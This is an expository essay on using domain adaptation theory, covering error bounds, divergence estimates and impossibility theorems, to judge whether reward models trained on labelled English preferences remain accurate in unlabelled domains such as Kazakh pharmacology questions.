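# Can domain adaptation theory predict when oversight signals generalize to domains without labels?

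## Training an overseer where labels exist and using it where they do not

In machine learning, domain adaptation is the study of predictors trained on one kind of data and used on another. The training data, which are labelled with correct answers, form the source domain, and the data the predictor is used on form the target domain. The hard part is estimating how often the predictor will be wrong in the target domain without any labels there.

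Developers of AI systems have the same problem with oversight. They cannot read everything a language model writes, so they leave much of the judging to an overseer, a person or model whose judgements they use to train or check an AI system. The most common automated overseer is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to reproduce those comparisons. They then train the assistant, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. The reward model will score any text, including text on questions or in languages for which people supplied no comparisons.

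### An expert question in Kazakh

Suppose a company trains a reward model on English speakers' comparisons of responses to consumer questions, such as those about recipes or travel plans. It then offers its assistant to pharmacists in Kazakhstan, who ask in Kazakh about drug interactions. To find out whether the reward model still works, the company needs people who read Kazakh, know pharmacology and have time to compare many responses.

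Such people are scarce in the public data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier general-purpose collections of human preferences and found only one that included languages other than English. Their own collection holds 40,476 comparisons. They required annotators to have a relevant degree for the 4,918 on science and engineering, and to be fluent in the language for the 8,063 multilingual ones. But the science part is in English and the multilingual annotators needed no degree, so no part of the collection consists of expert questions in another language. Kazakh is not among its 13 languages, and the smallest of those, Indonesian, has about 170 comparisons. Open voting also provides little data in most languages. One of the sources for *mR3* (2025), a family of multilingual reward models, is a set of 140,000 votes by visitors to the website Chatbot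 Arena. The votes span 126 languages, but 52% are in English, and only about a quarter are in the 122 languages other than English, Polish, Russian and Chinese.

Even test data are scarce for low-resource languages. The standard multilingual test for reward models covers 23 languages, none of them low-resource. *Lost in Translation* (2026) therefore added Bengali and Kazakh to its own benchmark, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro to translate the material.

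In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, described two usual ways to get trustworthy labels on a hard task, which are to try the output and see what happens or to pay someone more expert. Eventually there is no better expert to hire, and for some questions, such as whether an agent's actions would harm someone, nobody wants to find out by trying. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) conclude that it is hard by definition to know whether a reward model generalizes to a domain that is hard to measure. They propose testing generalization in loosely analogous cases where labels exist, such as from easy to hard mathematics, and reasoning from those results.

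### From comparisons to scores

The usual recipe for a reward model goes back to the Bradley–Terry model of preference. As Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, that model assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that the preferences we observe are a noisy reflection of it. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is then

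P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 for the first. The Bradley–Terry loss, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) writes out for a single pair, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response people actually preferred:

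loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss would be 0.20 if the annotators had preferred the first response and 1.70 if they had preferred the second. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over many thousands of pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss, so training does not fix the overall level of the scores from one prompt to the next. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of quality, does not depend on that level either. It is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the truly better response higher, by any margin, and guessing gives 50%.

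In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional human translations. On safety questions, the pairwise accuracy of one widely used reward model fell only from 93% in English to 87% in Ukrainian. But when they applied a single cut-off score to all languages, 23% of the English responses passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Pairwise accuracy is a sensible measure for an overseer that picks the better of two responses to one prompt, but it can badly mislead when the overseer filters harmful text at a fixed threshold. A forecast of pairwise accuracy, however good, would have the same problem.

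### Two ways a domain can change

For a reward model, the input x is a prompt and two responses, and the label y indicates which response is better. A domain is a distribution over inputs and labels. The source S and the target T can differ in two ways.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same, so P_S(x) differs from P_T(x) while P_S(y | x) = P_T(y | x). Translation is a clear example if the translation is accurate, because the better response in English should still be the better one in Ukrainian. A change of subject can also be covariate shift. Clymer and colleagues trained a reward model built on Meta's LLaMA-30B to judge responses to Python programming tasks, then tested it on questions about US history, where it was right 84% of the time. The subject matter was unrelated to the training data, but in both domains the better response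 was the one that followed the instruction.

In concept shift, the correct label for a given input changes, so P_S(y | x) differs from P_T(y | x). Wang and colleagues seem to have found an example. They told their annotators for programming questions to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the resulting comparisons did poorly on the programming parts of two benchmarks, scoring 65.5% and 54.8%. A reward model trained only on their science comparisons did better on both. They hypothesize that this happened because the benchmarks judge programs only by correctness. An annotator might reasonably prefer a tidy, well-commented program with a small bug to a correct program without comments, but the benchmarks always label the correct program as better.

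Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what one treats as the input, so the distinction is less firm than the formulas suggest. Clymer and colleagues built a source dataset in which the preferred response is always the shorter one and a target dataset in which it is always the longer one. Given the full text, the rule for a correct label is the same in both. But a reward model may have learned to judge by length during training, and if length is the only input, the correct label flips between the datasets. The same change can therefore be covariate shift in the text and concept shift in the features a model actually uses, and a developer generally doesn't know which features those are.

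The Kazakh pharmacists involve both kinds of change. Their language and subject are new, so the inputs change. Their needs also differ, so the better response can change even when the question is the same. A consumer asking about two medicines may be right to prefer a short, reassuring answer, while a pharmacist needs the dose limits and the exceptions. A translated benchmark can reveal only problems caused by the change in inputs, because it reuses the English labels, which is valid only if the better response is the same for everyone.

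### Weak teachers and strong students

The cases so far involve good labels from a different domain. Labels in the target domain can also be poor, as happens when people try to judge work that is beyond their ability. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI developed a way to study this problem while true labels are still available, using a small model in place of the human.

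They begin by fine-tuning the small model on true labels and measuring its accuracy, the weak performance. The small model then labels a fresh set of examples, and they fine-tune a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model is the student, and its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance. Last, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels to see what it could have done with perfect supervision, the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) puts the three numbers together:

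PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

With a teacher at 60%, a student at 68% and a ceiling at 80%, the PGR is 8/20, or 0.4. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as it would have if trained on true labels, and 0 means it did no better than its teacher.

PGR is unreliable when the teacher and ceiling are close. If the teacher scores 79% and the ceiling is 79.5%, a student at 80% has a PGR of 2, and a student at 78.5% has a PGR of −1. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 1.3 points, so the same student could easily get either result. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which uses a version of the ratio, averages the performances before dividing. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid wherever the weak model beats the ceiling. The open research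 group EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because teacher, student and ceiling were all practically perfect. These choices are reasonable, but they make an average PGR depend partly on which cases were included, so the raw accuracies are worth checking too.

Weak-to-strong training resembles domain adaptation, and Burns and colleagues expected many domain adaptation methods to carry over. But in their basic set-up, the teacher's examples, the student's examples and the test examples all come from the same dataset, so the labels get worse while the kind of input stays the same. A company with Kazakh pharmacists would face poor labels and new inputs together. It also could not compute a PGR for them, since the ceiling requires true labels. It would have to predict the student's performance from other evidence, and results on familiar tasks are an uncertain guide. In OpenAI's experiments,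 students did well on many language benchmarks but usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap in reward modelling.

### What it would mean to predict a failure

When a reward model fails in a new domain, someone can usually explain why. Wang and colleagues arrived at their explanation of the programming result after seeing the scores, though it may well be right.

Research funders have made this a general complaint. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* agenda says that most explanations of how language models fail outside their training distribution "amount to post-hoc stories", whereas a quantitative theory could have predicted the failures. According to the institute, training data determine a model's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs, and infinitely many functions agree on those inputs but diverge elsewhere. The institute's *The Alignment Project* page describes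 a funding programme, backed by a coalition of governments, companies and charities, that gave over £27 million to more than 60 alignment projects in its first round. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, similarly argues in its 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, that developers discover failures after deployment and patch the symptoms. It asks which signals, observable in advance, best predict later misbehaviour. Funders write agendas to attract proposals, so they have some reason to emphasise what is missing. The institute's examples also concern language models in general rather than reward models, though the programming case still fits the description.

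"Predict" can mean at least three things here, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A prediction can be an upper bound on target error, which guarantees, under stated assumptions, that the reward model will misjudge no more than a given percentage of pairs. It can be a numerical estimate of target accuracy, with no guarantee. Or it can be only a ranking, for example that the reward model will do worse on Kazakh pharmacology than on German recipes, or that one reward model will beat another in Kazakh. The invented figures below, all error rates on pairs, show how a prediction can succeed in one sense and fail in another.

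| Target domain | True error | Guaranteed ceiling | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consumer questions | 14% | 55% | 12% | 22% |
| English expert questions | 18% | 60% | 16% | 20% |
| Kazakh expert questions | 36% | 95% | 20% | 30% |

Every ceiling in the table holds, but none is a useful guarantee, because random guessing would be wrong only half the time. Theorists call such bounds vacuous. The ceilings still rank the three domains correctly. Estimate A also ranks them correctly and is within two points of the true error in two domains, but it misses by 16 points in Kazakh, the only domain where the company had no other way to learn the error rate. Estimate B is closer on average but puts the first two domains in the wrong order.

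Which of these matters depends on the decision. A correct ranking is enough for the company to decide where to send its few annotators, or which of two reward models to use. To decide whether the reward model is good enough for pharmacists at all, the company needs an estimate that is accurate in the worst domain as well as on average. If a single bad answer could do serious harm, it will want a low ceiling. The classical theorems of domain adaptation give a ceiling made up of the source error, a measure of how far apart the two sets of inputs are, and a third term that nobody can compute without target labels.

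## The error bound for a new domain, term by term

The best-known theorem in domain adaptation puts a ceiling on a predictor's error in a domain where nobody has checked it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for predictors that choose between two labels. A reward model does exactly that when it picks the better of two responses, so the theorem applies to its pairwise error, which is 1 minus its pairwise accuracy. Leaving aside the uncertainty that comes from finite samples, the bound is

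ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here h is the trained predictor, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target pairs that it misjudges. The predictor belongs to a model class H, the set of all predictors that training could have produced, such as every possible setting of the weights in one neural network. The divergence d(S, T), or HΔH-divergence, measures the difference between source and target inputs that predictors in H can detect. The last term, λ, is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single predictor in H can reach. The theorem allows the correct label for an input to differ between domains, but such differences raise λ, because no single predictor can then be right in both.

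### Where the bound comes from

The divergence is built from disagreements between predictors, which anyone can count without labels. Take two reward models h and h′ from the class and write ε_S(h, h′) for the share of source pairs on which they pick different responses, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same share in the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two shares that any pair of predictors in the class can produce:

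d(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ of |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|.

If two reward models disagree on 5% of English pairs and 30% of Kazakh pairs, the gap is 0.25 and the divergence is at least twice that, 0.5. In general, the divergence ranges from 0 to 2, so half the divergence ranges from 0 to 1.

Now let h* be the predictor that reaches the joint error, so that λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). Whenever h is wrong about a target pair, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. This is the triangle inequality for disagreement, and it gives

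ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).

By the definition of the divergence, the disagreement between h and h* in the target exceeds their disagreement in the source by at most half of d:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d(S, T).

In the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so ε_S(h, h*) is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Putting that in gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*),

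and the last two terms add up to λ.

The proof is short, but the bound it gives is loose. The triangle inequality counts pairs as errors when h judges them correctly but h* gets them wrong. More seriously, the divergence takes the worst case over any two predictors in the class, although the argument involves only h and h*. The worst case is needed because nobody knows which predictor h* is.

### Obtaining each term

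The developer can easily estimate the source error by holding back some labelled comparisons from training and counting the network's mistakes on them. With 1,000 held-out comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true source error is at most about 4 percentage points above the measured one, however large the network is.

For the divergence, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), gave a recipe that researchers still use. Pool equal numbers of unlabelled examples from the two domains, mark each one with the domain it came from, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier's error is e, the estimated divergence is

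2(1 − 2e).

A domain classifier that can only guess has an error of 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0, and one that never errs gives the maximum of 2. Half the divergence is therefore 2a − 1, where a is the classifier's accuracy. This estimate works because a good domain classifier identifies a region of inputs that is common in one domain and rare in the other, and the divergence measures how much the probability of such a region can differ between the two domains.

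The error bound is guaranteed only if the divergence used is at least as large as the true one, and this estimate can be too low. If training misses a better domain classifier, the domains are further apart than the estimate suggests. The method also considers only regions that one predictor can mark out, while the theorem concerns regions where two predictors disagree, which can be more varied. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that the method yields a lower bound on a lower bound, and that computing a valid upper bound is intractable even for linear classifiers. An error bound calculated this way may still be informative, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

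The full theorem also adds a term to the bound because finite unlabelled samples may not represent their domains. This term grows with the complexity of the model class. For a linear classifier on 1,600 word features, with a million unlabelled examples from each domain, the term is about 0.86 at 95% confidence. That alone exceeds the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss, even though this model class is tiny compared with language models.

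The joint error, λ, cannot be estimated without target labels, because it depends on how well predictors do in the target. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible, which was sensible because reviewers praise books and saucepans in much the same words. That assumption is harder to justify when consumers and pharmacists want different things from an answer.

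Disagreement among annotators also increases λ. Suppose that for every pair, one annotator in five would disagree with the other four, and that the developer measures errors against individual annotators' choices. No predictor can then get below 20% error in either domain. This makes λ at least 0.4 and the source error at least 0.2, so the bound on target error is at least 0.6 even if the source and target domains are identical. Scoring against the majority vote of many annotators avoids the problem but requires many annotations per pair.

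### When the ceiling reaches chance

Suppose a reward model misjudges 25% of source pairs, the divergence is 0.4 and the joint error is 0.05. The ceiling is

0.25 + ½ × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.50.

An error of 0.50 is chance for pairwise judgements, so the bound does not rule out that the reward model has become useless. Yet the domains are hard to tell apart, since a divergence of 0.4 corresponds to a domain classifier that is right only 60% of the time. A better reward model helps only a little. Even with no source error and no joint error, the bound reaches 0.50 once a domain classifier is right 75% of the time.

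Two languages are much easier to tell apart than that. A classifier can usually distinguish English from Kazakh in Cyrillic script by a single letter. Its error is then 0, so the divergence is 2 and the error bound is at least 100%, whatever the reward model's true accuracy. A network can also separate English from Ukrainian perfectly. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model whose error on safety questions rose only from 7% to 13% between those languages, but the theorem gives an upper bound of 107%.

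This is because a network large enough to recognise Ukrainian could also implement a reward model that makes the usual choices in English and the opposite choices in Ukrainian. No amount of testing in English can distinguish that model from the ordinary one, so a theorem that covers every predictor in the model class has to allow for it. Ordinary training probably never produces such a model, but the bound does not take into account which predictors training tends to produce.

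Sometimes the pessimism is warranted. On Clymer and colleagues' length datasets, a reward model that had learned to prefer short responses would make no errors in the source and would get every target pair wrong. If the model class also contains a predictor that follows the instructions, the joint error λ is near 0 and the divergence accounts for the whole failure, because the two predictors agree on every source pair and disagree on every target pair. If the class contains only rules about length, λ is 1. Enlarging the model class thus tends to lower the joint error and raise the divergence, and for a large network the divergence is likely to be the term that makes the bound too large to be useful.

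A bound too loose to limit the error could still rank domains correctly, and the early evidence for this is mixed. Ben-David and colleagues used Amazon reviews of clothing as the target and reviews of other products as sources. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, which made the bound useless as a limit on error, but the more distant sources did give higher error. The bound also helped decide how much weight to give a few labelled clothing reviews against many labelled reviews of other products. In every case they plotted, the weight that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave low error. With values close to those in their data, the formula implied that once a developer has about 3,130 labelled target examples, it is best to ignore the source data. These results are encouraging, but they come from linear classifiers and a single collection of reviews.

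The 2006 experiments went less well for the ranking. There, Ben-David and colleagues trained a program on financial news to label words with their parts of speech, then used it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing the words, and for each they reported the training loss, the estimated divergence and the error on the abstracts:

| Representation of the words | Training loss | Estimated divergence | Target error |
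|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Features learned from unlabelled text in both domains | 0.07 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

With the original features, the divergence was close to its maximum. Half of it alone would put the ceiling on the error near 90%, but the program mislabelled only a quarter of the words. The two measurable columns correctly rank the learned features first, but they also rank the random projection above the original features, which is badly wrong. The random projection made the domains look alike by discarding information that the program needed. Losing that information presumably raised the joint error, which the experiment did not measure.

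An obvious remedy for the language problem is to measure divergence in the reward model's internal features, where a Kazakh question and its English translation may lie close together. The theorem also holds for features, and the error bound may well be lower. But λ must then be small for those features too, and low divergence is no evidence that it is. Later impossibility theorems show this more generally.

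### Other measures of distance

Theorists have proposed many replacements for the HΔH-divergence. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour et al., 2009) introduced the discrepancy distance to handle losses other than a count of mistakes. Others use f-divergences or the Wasserstein distance, which also appears in a later bound specific to reward models. According to *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko et al., 2020), most of the resulting bounds add a measure of distance to the source error, while a few multiply the two. Those that multiply typically use importance weights, the ratio of each example's probability in the target to its probability in the source.

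| Measure | What it compares | What the bound assumes | What the data can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| HΔH-divergence | How often two predictors disagree in each domain, for the worst two in the class | Two possible labels; a small joint error | Unlabelled inputs give a lower estimate of the divergence. The joint error needs target labels. |
| Discrepancy distance | The same, with the size of the disagreement in place of a count | A loss that obeys the triangle inequality; similar best predictors in the two domains | Unlabelled inputs suffice for the distance in simple model classes, but the calculation is intractable for neural networks. Comparing the best predictors needs target labels. |
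| Wasserstein distance | How far, on average, source inputs must move to match the target inputs | Predictions that change only gradually as the input changes; a small joint error | Unlabelled inputs give the distance, but the usual estimate is far too high when inputs have many dimensions. The joint error needs target labels. |
| f-divergence | The average of a chosen function of the ratio between target and source probabilities | A small joint error; for many choices of function, no target inputs that are impossible in the source | Unlabelled inputs give an approximation, which is hard to compute reliably for neural networks. The joint error needs target labels. |
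| Rényi divergence, with importance weights | How large the importance weights become | Covariate shift; no target inputs that are impossible in the source | Unlabelled inputs and source labels are enough if both assumptions hold. |

The assumptions in the last row can solve this problem in favourable conditions. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds. Only three were free of terms that need either target labels or an untestable assumption that the term is small, and none of the 25 papers had calculated the value of its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore calculated four bounds themselves, on digit and X-ray image tasks that satisfied both assumptions in the last row, and all four were above 1.

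Much of the excess came from the size of the networks rather than the change of domain. *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* (Partovi Nia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with no change of domain. For a small network trained on 50,000 images of digits, a classical bound allows the error on new images to exceed the training error by 1.185, even though no error can exceed 1. Breitholtz and Johansson reduced this part of the excess with a PAC-Bayes bound, which includes a penalty that grows as the network's trained weights move further from a starting guess. Because a random guess makes the penalty enormous, they trained the network briefly on part of the data, used the resulting weights as the guess, and calculated the bound on the rest. Some of the bounds then became tight, and the best one they could calculate without target labels used importance weights.

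Useful upper bounds on error are therefore possible for neural networks, but they relied on overlap between the source and target domains, which a new language removes. If Kazakh text never occurs in the source, every English example has an importance weight of zero, so reweighting leaves no examples to use. A change of topic within English is more promising because the consumer questions in the source may include some expert ones, though a reward model's developer would still have to assume covariate shift without verifying it.

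### Measuring the change in labels separately

The joint error combines things a developer would like to separate, including label noise, the limits of the model class and real changes in what counts as a good answer. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) starts from a 2019 bound by Zhao and colleagues that replaces the joint error with a direct measure of concept shift. The bound's third term is the average difference between the source and target labels for the same input, averaged over whichever domain gives the smaller value.

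Some inputs have a label in only one of the domains. For example, the company's English-speaking annotators never saw responses in Kazakh, and the source distribution is compatible with any preference they might have had between two such responses. Chen and Xia show that when the domains contain different inputs, the concept-shift term can take arbitrary values, so nobody can estimate it.

Their solution is to compare labels for similar inputs instead of identical ones. An optimal transport plan matches source inputs to target inputs so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, apart from a small penalty that makes the best plan unique. The cost of this plan is their measure of covariate shift. To get concept shift, they take each matched pair of inputs, compare the distributions of labels at the two points, and average the differences. For pairwise judgements the label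 distribution is just the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. If that probability is 0.9 for an English comparison and 0.6 for its Kazakh match, the pair contributes 0.3. The bound is then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L_h L′ × (covariate shift) + L × (concept shift).

The constant L_h limits how quickly the predictor's output can change with the input. L′ limits how quickly the loss can change with the output, and L limits how quickly it can change with the label. If the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the label, L′ and L are both 1. A misjudged pair then has a loss of at least one half, so a bound on the average loss must be doubled to bound the pairwise error, which is the share of pairs misjudged.

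In practice, researchers observe only the annotators' choices, not their probabilities, so the estimate of concept shift is the average difference between the observed labels of matched examples, weighted by the transport plan. This estimate requires labelled samples from both domains, while the covariate term needs only inputs. Because high dimensions exaggerate distances between samples, Chen and Xia split each domain's sample in half, measure the distance between the halves, which should ideally be zero, and use it to correct the distance between domains.

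Noisy preferences distort the concept-shift estimate. If annotators split 80 to 20 on a comparison in English and the same way on its Kazakh match, there is no concept shift. But two labels drawn at random, one from each language, will differ 32% of the time, so the estimate will be 0.32. Chen and Xia prove that the noise in the two domains bounds this bias, and they expect the noise to be small in practice, though for human preferences it often isn't.

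The bound has tracked error fairly well on data with real measurements. In the 2025 paper, a network trained on one family of enzymes predicted the temperature at which variants change state, and the bound was compared with the error on 179 other families. Chen and Xia (2026), *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, used 60 families as the source and the other 120 as targets. The bound followed the actual error closely in both papers, and in the 2026 paper the main cause of failure was concept shift between families. The 2026 paper also tested the bound on images, where it tracked the error well on coloured digits. On photographs and drawings of objects, using 2,048 features from a larger network, the bound was looser but still rose and fell with the error within each training run. Large reward models also have many features, so they probably resemble this case more than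 the digits.

Each of these calculations used labels from the target, so the results are not the forecasts an overseer's developer needs, although the 2025 paper describes the method as predicting error before deployment. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) explains why concept shift makes some target labels unavoidable. To learn how labels depend on inputs in a domain, one has to observe the two together there. A company with 400 labelled comparisons from Kazakh pharmacists could measure its reward model's error directly, to within about five points, without a bound. The separate terms could still help it decide what to do about a high error. If most of the error came from concept shift, translating more of the English comparisons would waste money, and the company would have to pay pharmacists for new ones.

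## What unlabelled target data cannot reveal

Once the assistant is running in Kazakhstan, the company can collect millions of pharmacists' prompts and the assistant's responses for free, but having pharmacists judge those responses is expensive. Several theorems show that a large volume of unlabelled data cannot make up for the missing labels unless the company also assumes something about how the two domains are related.

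### Two standards that fit every label

In the company's English data, the better response might always have been both more complete and easier to read. The labels would then fit completeness and readability equally well as standards of a good answer. Suppose the two standards favour different responses in 30% of the pharmacists' pairs, and the reward model picks the more readable response in all of those. Suppose also that its mistakes where the standards agree make up 10% of all pairs. Its pairwise accuracy is then 90% if readability is the right standard and 60% if completeness is.

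The company has the same data in both cases, so any method of estimating accuracy gives the same answer in both. An estimate of 75% is 15 points off either way, and any other estimate is further off under one of the standards. The company may be fairly sure that pharmacists want complete answers, but that knowledge comes from outside the data and doesn't show which of two Kazakh responses leaves out an important interaction. Reward learning researchers call this problem partial identifiability, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes it as the main obstacle to using learned rewards for new purposes.

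In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version. They suppose that the developer has unlimited data, and so knows the labelled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly. The developer can then work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the assumptions leave a single possibility for how the target labels depend on the inputs. If they do, the developer can calculate the accuracy from that relationship. If instead two possible labellings fit the data but differ on some target inputs, consider a classifier that, wherever they differ, chooses a label that is less likely under the first labelling than under the second. Its error is higher under the first labelling, but the developer cannot tell from the data which labelling is correct. Estimating accuracy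 is therefore as hard in general as finding the right labels.

The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two labellings, and a particular reward model may do better. For example, if the company's model had matched the completeness standard on half of the disputed pairs and the readability standard on the other half, its accuracy would be 75% under both.

Garg and colleagues also point out that an estimate can be right under one common assumption and wrong under another. Besides covariate shift, researchers often assume label shift, in which the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, an overseer might reject responses that contain fabricated references. In the source, half of all responses are bad, half of the bad ones contain a fabricated reference, and none of the good ones do. The overseer therefore rejects 25%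 of responses and wrongly accepts another 25%, which is its error. In the target it rejects only 10%. Under label shift, half of the bad responses still contain a fabricated reference, so 20% of responses are bad and the overseer's error is 10%. Under covariate shift, a response without fabricated references is as likely to be bad as it was in the source, where a third of such responses were bad. A third of the 90% that the overseer accepts are then bad, and its error is 30%. If the company can observe only the references, it cannot tell whether the error has fallen to 10% or risen to 30%.

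Monitoring the inputs over time can also miss changes in the correct labels. If medical guidance changes overnight while pharmacists ask the same questions and the policy gives the same responses, the correct labels change but the inputs do not. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic calculated from the inputs alone then keeps the same distribution. The reward model's scores and confidence are also calculated from the inputs, so an alarm based on them would not go off.

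An overseer also cannot avoid the problem by using a method that outputs a set of possible labels, chosen to contain the true one with a given probability. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that a method with no target labels must sometimes include spurious labels for its sets to be valid under every labelling that fits the data. When the overseer is comparing two responses, a set containing both labels only means that either response could be better.

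### Similar inputs or a good joint predictor

The classical error bound contains a divergence and a joint error, and it covers methods that train on the source and ignore the target. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that algorithms that also learn from unlabelled target data still need both terms to be small. One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough, and the other shows that covariate shift and a small joint error are not enough. Each proof constructs a set of source and target inputs. Whatever the algorithm and however much data it gets, some labelling of the target meets the theorem's conditions and, with a probability of at least one half, gives the algorithm an error of at least 50%.

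A toy overseer whose only input is the number of words in a response can illustrate both constructions. Its model class contains rules of the form "accept if shorter than t words".

To illustrate the theorem about small divergence, suppose the source is 100 responses with odd word counts from 1 to 199, all of them unacceptable, and the target is 100 responses with even word counts from 2 to 200. Any range of lengths contains almost the same share of each domain, with a gap of at most 1 in 100, so half the divergence is only 0.01. Covariate shift also holds, because the domains share no word counts and so no input can have two different labels. But the target responses could all be unacceptable, like the source responses, or all be acceptable. An algorithm receives the same data in both cases, and each decision it makes about a target response is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its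 error rates in the two cases therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The classical bound still holds, because the joint error is 1 if the target responses are acceptable, but the unlabelled data cannot show whether they are.

For the theorem about small joint error, the domains have to look different:

| Responses | Share of source | Source label | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
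| Up to 970 words | 97% | Acceptable | 0% |
| 971 to 990 words | 2% | Unacceptable | 0% |
| 991 to 999 words, odd counts | 1% | Acceptable | 0% |
| 992 to 1,000 words, even counts | 0% | None | 100% |

If the long target responses are acceptable, a rule that accepts everything makes no target errors and is wrong on 2% of the source. If they are unacceptable, a rule that accepts only responses of up to 970 words makes no target errors and is wrong on 1% of the source. The joint error is at most 2% in both cases, and covariate shift holds again. The algorithm's error rates on the target still add up to 100% across the two cases.

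The same example shows why importance weights can make target predictions worse. Ordinary training picks the 970-word rule, which has the lower source error. Giving more weight to source responses about as long as the target's leads training to pick the rule that accepts everything, because the source responses closest in length are acceptable. One of these rules is right about every target response and the other is always wrong, but only target labels could show which one is right.

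Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is close to irrelevant in this setting. Assuming it adds nothing when the divergence and the joint error are both small, and it can't replace either condition. The assumption is even less useful for long texts, because two samples will almost never share a text, and when they share none, any labels are consistent with covariate shift. An accurate translation is useful because it pairs each Kazakh comparison with a particular English comparison that has the same label, which is a much stronger assumption than covariate shift.

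### Making the two domains look alike

Many methods try to reduce a large divergence by training a network whose internal features look similar in both domains. In domain-adversarial training, one part of the network is trained to identify the domain from the features, while the rest is trained to produce features that make this difficult but still give a low source error. This aims to reduce both the divergence and the source error, the two terms of the bound that a developer can estimate. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which both terms reach zero and every target prediction is wrong.

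| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs x, spread evenly | From −1 to 0 | From 1 to 2 |
| The label is 1 when | x > −0.5 | x < 1.5 |
| Feature z | x + 1 | x − 1 |
| In terms of z, the label is 1 when | z > 0.5 | z < 0.5 |

Before the transformation, the rule "1 if x is between −0.5 and 1.5" is right everywhere in both domains, so the joint error is 0. Afterwards, both domains are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the source input −0.2, with label 1, and the target input 1.8, with label 0, have both become 0.8. Any prediction at 0.8 is right in one domain and wrong in the other, and the same is true at every other transformed value. Source error and target error therefore add up to 1 for every predictor. Training on the source labels reduces the source error to 0, which raises the target error to 1. The transformation has increased the joint error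 from 0 to 1, but a developer without target labels can't detect the increase.

A better transformation than this one may exist, with features that match across domains and keep the labels consistent, but the data may not be enough to identify it. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) constructed such a case in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. To apply it to oversight, suppose that responses vary in correctness and length, each measured from −1 to 1, and that a response is good when its correctness is above 0. In the source, all correct responses are short and all incorrect ones are long. In the target, the reverse is true. A network that may keep only one of the two measurements can keep correctness, or it can keep length and learn to accept short responses. Either measurement has the same distribution in both domains and allows a perfect source predictor,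 but the predictor based on correctness has a target error of 0 and the one based on length has a target error of 1.

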